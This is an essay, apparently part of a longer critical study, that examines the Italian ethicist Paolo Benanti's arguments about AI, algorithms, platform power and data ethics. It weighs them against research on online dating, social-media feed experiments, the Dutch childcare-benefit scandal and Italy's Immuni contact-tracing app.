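Researchers often share Benanti's gloom. *The Overlooked and the Overstudied*, a 2025 review of qualitative research, reports that studies often portray online dating as a system that puts efficiency above emotional depth. Some of that gloom may be prejudice. In an experiment in *Exploring Prejudice Toward Tinder* (2026), about 480 participants read how a couple had met, and they judged the couple more harshly if the two had met on Tinder or Facebook than if they had met offline. The judgments were about as harsh for Facebook as for Tinder, so the prejudice seems to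 be against meeting online in general.

Ershov, Fong and Yildirim (2026) found in *What Happens When Dating Goes Online?* that online dating made Americans more likely to choose partners like themselves in some respects and less likely in others. Desktop dating sites made them less likely to pair up by education and employment. Mobile apps also made them less likely to pair up by employment, but more likely to pair up by race.

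Benanti overreaches when he says this generation is the first to be tempted to step back from love. Families and matchmakers chose partners for centuries, and Kowal and colleagues cite research that found similar levels of love in arranged and freely chosen marriages.

### Efficiency, ends and the radiologist

Benanti grants that digital systems can be more efficient than people, but he says no machine could ever answer the question of what ends to pursue. He told Cavallari that the atomic bomb was more efficient than the pistol, and that this did not make it good. A car is more efficient if it uses less petrol between two places, but its efficiency does not determine where the driver should go.

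He applies this to medicine. He says machines can already replace doctors for some diagnoses, and asks whether artificial intelligence will make radiologists extinct. He argues that answering yes means saying there is no difference between a human being and a machine. That doesn't follow, because a job can disappear when a machine does the task well enough, however else the machine and the worker differ. Tractors replaced plough horses in this way.

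His point about ends is much stronger, and it applies even to routine X-rays. Training slides from the Italian region of Emilia-Romagna describe a system that won European certification in April 2022. It reads chest X-rays, reports the normal ones by itself and sends the rest to a radiologist, which could automate 15–40% of the daily reporting work. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 X-rays. On a cautious setting, such a system reports 200 as normal and misses nothing, while on a less cautious one it reports 400 as normal and misses one tumour. Measuring speed cannot settle whether the extra time saved is worth a missed tumour, because that depends on what the hospital values.

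The point also holds for an AI that prescribes drugs. Suppose a state lets an AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. People still decide the ends, because they chose the goal, the list and how quickly supervision loosens.

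His "ever" is harder to defend. If a patient with incurable cancer asks a current AI model whether to choose harsh treatment or comfort, it can give a reasoned answer, perhaps a good one. A better argument is that the patient has to live with the choice and so should have the authority to make it, however good the advice. This limits the authority of doctors as well as machines. Benanti also asks why every culture has honoured people who devote their lives to caring for others, and he wants machines to improve that care, especially for the weakest.

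### Education between the generations

If machines cannot choose ends, people must be taught to choose them. Benanti calls education the first moral task for the generations entering a fully digital world. He told Cavallari that other animals have instincts, like the lion's for catching prey, while humans lack them and so are very fallible. In his view, humans can still seek what is good, just and beautiful, and education makes up for the missing instinct. (Lions are a poor example, since cubs take about two years to learn to hunt.) In Dotti's account of the book, the challenge is to pass values and a sense of life's meaning from one generation to the next.

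In Madrid five years later, Benanti still described education as a gift from one generation to a younger one of the skills it needs "to survive as humans" in its own time. But he said that in the digital world, teaching now runs from young to old, because the older generation did not grow up in the new era. He called for a pact in which both generations work together to pass on their values. He also wants adults to use AI to give every child personalised learning tools, so that none is left behind.

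The anthropologist Margaret Mead described a similar reversal in *Culture and Commitment* (1970), arguing that the world was changing so fast that adults would have to learn from their children. She wrote before home computers existed, so digital technology cannot be the only cause of the reversal.

The reversal also raises a problem for Benanti. If older people do not understand the new world, it is not obvious why they should teach anyone how to live in it. His pact makes most sense if the young can pass on technical skill and the old can pass on moral experience. A fourteen-year-old girl can teach her grandfather to use a phone, but he may know more than she does about trusting one person for fifty years.

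## Algorithms, data and power

The difference between efficiency and ends is not Benanti's only reason for wanting an ethics of machines. In an essay of 19 September 2020 for *Tuttolibri*, the book supplement of La Stampa, he reasoned from the nature of data:

1. Data are a map of reality, not reality itself.
2. Every map reduces what it depicts.
3. Machines decide on the basis of data.
4. So machines will always be fallible.
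5. So they need an ethics.

Benanti illustrated the point about maps with a short story by Jorge Luis Borges, in which an empire's mapmakers draw a map as large as the empire itself. Later generations find it useless and leave it to rot. A map helps travellers because it leaves most things out, and the same is true of data. A bank's file on a customer may record that she missed three payments but not that she was in hospital.

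Machines that work from such files will make mistakes, but it is too strong to say they always will. The data for a chess position include everything the rules take into account, and programmers have computed perfect play for every position with seven pieces or fewer. People also work from incomplete descriptions. A loan officer who reads the same file has no more information than the machine, although he can call the customer to learn more.

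The last step is the weakest, because bathroom scales are also fallible and need only calibration. If error were the only problem, careful testing and a person with the authority to correct mistakes might be enough.

Some objections to algorithms would remain even if they made fewer errors. Between 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to help choose which claims to check, and one of the inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Better testing could have reduced the false accusations, but it could not have settled whether officials may treat foreigners as more likely to commit fraud.

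Benanti himself pointed out, in his conversation with Prendes in Madrid, that an accurate system can also serve a bad end. He imagined founding a betting company and using an algorithm to find people with a gambling addiction, so that they would gamble more. This algorithm would do more harm the better it worked, so the need for an ethics doesn't depend on machines being fallible. Benanti's conclusion is therefore easier to defend without the map argument.

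### Algocracy and algor-ethics

Benanti warns against algocracy, or rule by algorithms. The Dutch case came close to it, because officials used a score to help decide which families to suspect. His remedy is algor-ethics, a common language for turning ethical principles into instructions a machine can follow.

Benanti gave an example in a May 2020 blog post, which Aguirre González quotes, about using machine learning to design taxes. He wrote that fairness is not the same as optimising the system. One set of tax rates might give a country the highest total income, while another gives a slightly lower total but leaves the poorest tenth better off. A program can calculate both results, but it will pick the fairer one only if somebody has specified how much the poorest count, and algor-ethics would supply that instruction.

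Agreeing on the number is the hard part. In *Le macchine sapienti* (2018), Benanti lists 18 questions for the people who govern AI. One is whether an intrusion into private life is necessary and proportionate, and another is how to balance privacy against public security and companies' interests. These questions are sensible, but they are written for officials and are not yet in a language machines can use. Aguirre González, who mostly agrees with Benanti, also thinks he is sometimes unclear about how his general principles apply to particular problems.

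### Dataism and the oracle

On pages 90 to 93 of *Digital Age*, Benanti discusses the authority people give to machines. Dataism is the view that everything, people included, is data processing, and that authority should pass to whatever processes data best. Benanti thinks it is taking on "the traits of a religious creed", although it has no congregation or places of worship. Myths once justified the authority of gods, and humanist ideas later did the same for human beings. Now, he says, the "prophets of Silicon Valley" are telling a new story that justifies the authority of algorithms and big data.

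One of the prophets Benanti names is the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, and much of Benanti's description is Harari's own. In an article for the Financial Times in August 2016, Harari described the same shift from divine to human to algorithmic authority, in nearly the same words. He also compared trust in the invisible hand of the market with trust in the invisible hand of the data flow, a comparison Benanti repeats. "Prophet" is a little unfair to Harari, who has called a critical examination of dataism an urgent political and economic project.

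Benanti's comparison of machines to oracles belongs to the same argument. But people are often right to trust things they can't explain. Most passengers don't know how an altimeter works, yet they still want the pilot to trust it. Engineers have tested altimeters against known heights, whereas no one at Delphi published a record of failed prophecies. The comparison therefore fits best when people stop asking how often a machine has been right. It fits current language models less well than older software because the models readily generate explanations, though a fluent explanation may not match the process that produced the answer.

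On page 139, Benanti connects this to "digital illiteracy". He says that information pours over people every day like a river in flood, that they can no longer tell what it is worth, and that this may leave citizens incapable of autonomy.

There is good evidence for the first part. In a study of 3,446 American high-school students, which Stanford researchers published in 2019, about half accepted an anonymous Facebook video that came from Russia as strong evidence of voter fraud in the United States. In the Stanford group's later trial with 499 students, six lessons on checking a website by looking up what others say about it made students noticeably better at judging sources. That supports Benanti's emphasis on education, but such lessons don't help students check pages that a platform never showed them.

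Harari and Byung-Chul Han both worry about digital technology, but they disagree with Benanti about what people could lose to it. Harari denies that free will exists, so in his view algorithms cannot take it away. They can only make better decisions than people do or help a dictator control people. Han thinks that real freedom exists among friends and in communities, and that digital capitalism exploits a false, individual version of it. Jeremy Bentham designed a prison, the panopticon, in which a guard could watch inmates who could not see him. In Han's digital panopticon, the inmates happily expose themselves. Han puts capitalism at the centre of his analysis, while a reviewer for the Italian magazine Doppiozero complained that Harari's 600-page *Nexus* uses the word only seven times. Benanti holds that freedom and responsibility are real and that good rules can protect them. Aguirre González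 prefers this view but warns that it may look naive, because a few companies dominate the field and disclose little.

### Platforms and the state

Benanti told Cavallari that society now contains "new political subjects", mostly algorithms that mediate between people on digital platforms. Calling an algorithm a political subject is risky because it suggests that nobody is to blame for what happens. In 2018 Facebook changed its feed to favour posts that drew comments and reactions from friends, and its researchers later warned that the change rewarded outrage. Benanti's phrase has some truth here, since Facebook's managers probably did not intend this effect, but they chose which posts to favour and could have changed that choice.

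He also said that the big digital companies are replacing the power of the state, since they provide identity, offer education and mint coins. His example of a coin was bitcoin, which no company issues. Facebook's planned currency, Libra, would have been a better example, but its failure is evidence against his claim. Facebook announced Libra in June 2019, regulators objected, and the project sold its assets in early 2022 without launching.

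States also gain power from digital technology. In *Potere digitale*, Torchia (2026) argues that digital power is a new kind of power, which the large platforms wield, and also a new way of exercising public power. The Dutch tax authority is an example. Benanti also discusses state power in *Le macchine sapienti*, where he describes Sesame Credit, a Chinese company that scores its customers, and says that such scores can train people to behave as a government wishes. He expected China to create an official index of its citizens, with travel and internet access as rewards. China has kept blacklists, for example of people who ignore court debts, but it did not build the single national score that many Western writers predicted.

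### From prediction to steering

In Madrid, Benanti explained how an algorithm gains power over people. The method that predicts when a ship's engine will fail can also predict which film someone will want to watch. The prediction doesn't affect the engine, but a platform shows its predictions to the viewer as a list of suggestions. When he picks a film from the list, the platform records his choice as evidence of his taste and suggests more films like it, so the prediction helps bring about what it predicted. Benanti concludes that this limits or modifies people's freedom.

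"Modifies" is more accurate. A bookshop window also influences what people buy, and people don't usually call that a loss of freedom. But a streaming service changes what it shows each customer every day, using a record of what worked before. How worrying this is depends on the service's aim. A service that wants people to enjoy a film has less reason to exploit their weaknesses than one that wants to keep them watching late into the night.

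Speaking about politics, Benanti told Cavallari that the algorithm can make many people change their minds. Researchers have since tested this by randomly changing people's feeds.

The largest test took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election. In a study published in *Science* in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for a random group of users. The study had about 23,000 participants on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Over three months, people with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts, but their political opinions and their hostility to the other party did not measurably change.

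A newer experiment on X, published in *Nature* in 2026 by Germain Gauthier and colleagues, found an effect. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Those who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved in a conservative direction on some questions. For example, they became about five percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise. Switching the algorithm off did not move people back. According to the researchers, this was because the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards.

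That may also explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect on Facebook, where the participants had already spent years with the algorithm before it was removed. Other possible reasons are that Meta was using emergency measures against misinformation during part of the study, and that the participants' friends still had their usual feeds.

The posts an algorithm promotes can also affect how people feel about the other party. During the 2024 campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers. After ten days, people who saw fewer such posts felt about two degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt about two degrees colder.

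Feeds can change people's opinions, but only by a few points and on some subjects. Neither switch in the X experiment changed which party people supported. Benanti's claim is true of large populations, where a shift of a few points involves many people, but it is misleading if it suggests that a platform can persuade most of its users to believe anything.

### Contact tracing and Immuni

On 21 March 2020, with Italian hospitals overwhelmed by the pandemic, Benanti wrote on his blog that people had to donate their location data so that a system could automatically warn anyone who had been near an infected person. He acknowledged that this would "certainly" harm privacy, but wrote that privacy is no use when you are dead ("la privacy da morti non serve").

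This argument is too broad, since it would justify almost any measure against a deadly disease. By May he had become more careful. In an interview by Arduini (2020) for the Catholic news agency SIR, he said a tracing app must meet three conditions: the people behind it must work for the community, use the data only to treat people better, and keep it no longer than necessary. If these were met, he said, giving data would resemble paying a tax for the health service. He now called the choice between privacy and community a "false dilemma", because the app Italy had chosen, Immuni, would be anonymous.

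The design had changed more than his principles. Immuni used a system from Apple and Google and did not collect locations. Each phone broadcast random codes over Bluetooth and changed them every few minutes, and nearby phones stored the codes for two weeks. If a user tested positive and agreed to share her codes, the other phones downloaded them and looked for a match. Her contacts received a warning, but no central computer held a list of who had met whom.

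The app's legal basis was article 6 of decree-law 28 of 2020, which Bergonzini (2020) examined that June in *Non solo privacy. Pandemia, contact tracing e diritti fondamentali*. Article 6 ruled out tracking users' locations, protected people who refused the app, and required the deletion of personal data by the end of the year. Because the app was voluntary, Benanti's earlier word "donate" describes it better than his comparison with a tax.

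Immuni protected privacy well but did little against the virus. By the end of 2020 it had been downloaded about ten million times in a country of 60 million. Only around 10,000 users had shared a positive result through it, while Italy had recorded about two million infections. A health worker had to enter a code to unlock each upload, and the Veneto region did not start doing this until the autumn. In October the government had to order local health authorities to enter the codes. Benanti had told Arduini that the app would be useless without tests and a working health service. He had also warned that a response built around smartphones would treat children, the old and the poor as second-class.

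England and Wales did much better with the same Apple and Google technology. Their app had about 16.5 million regular users and sent 1.7 million warnings between late September and the end of December 2020. Chris Wymant and colleagues estimated in *Nature* (2021) that the app prevented 284,000 infections by one method and 594,000 by another. Benanti was therefore right that tracing could save lives, but he was wrong to say in March that it required people to give up their location data.

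For once, Harari and Han both held views close to Benanti's. Harari accepted the use of location data if citizens could watch the government just as closely. Han thought an anonymous app was quite harmless compared with what people already reveal on social media. Link and Think's *the fight for privacy is a fight for democracy* (2020) objected that the infrastructure might stay on millions of phones after the emergency and gradually acquire other uses.

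Part of this came true. Parliament extended the deadline twice, and from June 2021 Italians could use Immuni to obtain the Covid certificate, which they soon needed to eat inside a restaurant and later to go to work. But the government closed the app at the end of 2022. Benanti's test of time limits was useful because the legal deadline forced politicians to justify each extension.

The episode is also his best evidence that platforms take over functions of the state. Britain and France wanted apps that would send data to a central server. Apple would not relax its Bluetooth restrictions for them, and Britain abandoned its first design in June 2020. Two companies had in effect decided what a health ministry could build, though they had also protected citizens' privacy from their governments.

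### A harder view since 2024

Benanti has since become more pessimistic about power. In *Il crollo di Babele*, Benanti (2024) contrasts the Arab Spring of 2011, when people saw social media as instruments of freedom, with the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He also gives a technical reason for his pessimism. Microprocessors moved computing power from mainframes to individuals. The smartphone put that power in everyone's pocket but made it depend on a network. With AI, much of the work happens in distant data centres, and users hardly know which part their phone does. He fears that democracy, which now depends on computers, will become an "oligarchy of the cloud".

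He added that attempts to regulate the platforms had not yet succeeded. That was too sweeping even then, because the European Union's Digital Services Act had applied to the largest platforms since August 2023. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the act.

*La nuova logica del dominio* ("The New Logic of Domination"), which Laterza published in 2026, is about what Benanti calls computational power. The philosopher Sebastiano Maffettone explains in his review that April, *L'eterna lotta tra etica e potere*, that Benanti starts from the French philosophers Michel Foucault, who described how factories, prisons and hospitals discipline the people inside them, and Gilles Deleuze, who described a newer kind of control that works everywhere. Benanti applies their ideas to software. A driver may soon buy a licence to use a car's software rather than the car, so the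 company keeps some control after the sale. With language models, power comes from controlling the processes that generate information.

According to Maffettone, Benanti concludes that what began as the democratisation of information has become the greatest concentration of power in human history. Gaggi (2026), in *Non si vede ma è ovunque*, reports the comparison behind this conclusion: IBM's mainframes handled only the operations of companies and governments, while today's platforms control basic aspects of daily life for billions of people.

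This is plausible as a claim about reach, but power also depends on what its holders can do to people. Ranking the platforms first in history ignores the large difference between having a man shot, as Stalin could, and closing his account, as a platform can, even if the account is his livelihood.

Both reviewers admire the book, but Maffettone is not a detached judge because he teaches at LUISS with Benanti and wrote an article with him that June. The article (Benanti and Maffettone, 2026) is about "algorithmic banality", their term for a system's tendency to churn out answers where people need to form questions. Gaggi mentions fifty pages of bibliographical notes, so the 2026 book has the scholarly apparatus that *Digital Age* lacked.

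Benanti's opinion of the technology companies has changed most. In 2020 he told Cavallari that the companies themselves were raising the problem of their power, and that some were looking for international forums on ethics. In *Tre nodi da considerare tra emancipazione digitale e difesa dei diritti* (2026), he argues that one current in the industry uses the language of democratisation and free expression to convey a radical right-wing ideology, and that this erodes democratic institutions.

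Benanti's view of surveillance has hardened too. In *Sorveglianza digitale* (February 2026), he wrote that the link between being connected and being watched is "a structural feature of the system". That describes companies that depend on advertising very well. But Immuni connected millions of phones without recording where anyone went, so surveillance depends on how people design and pay for a network, not just on connection.
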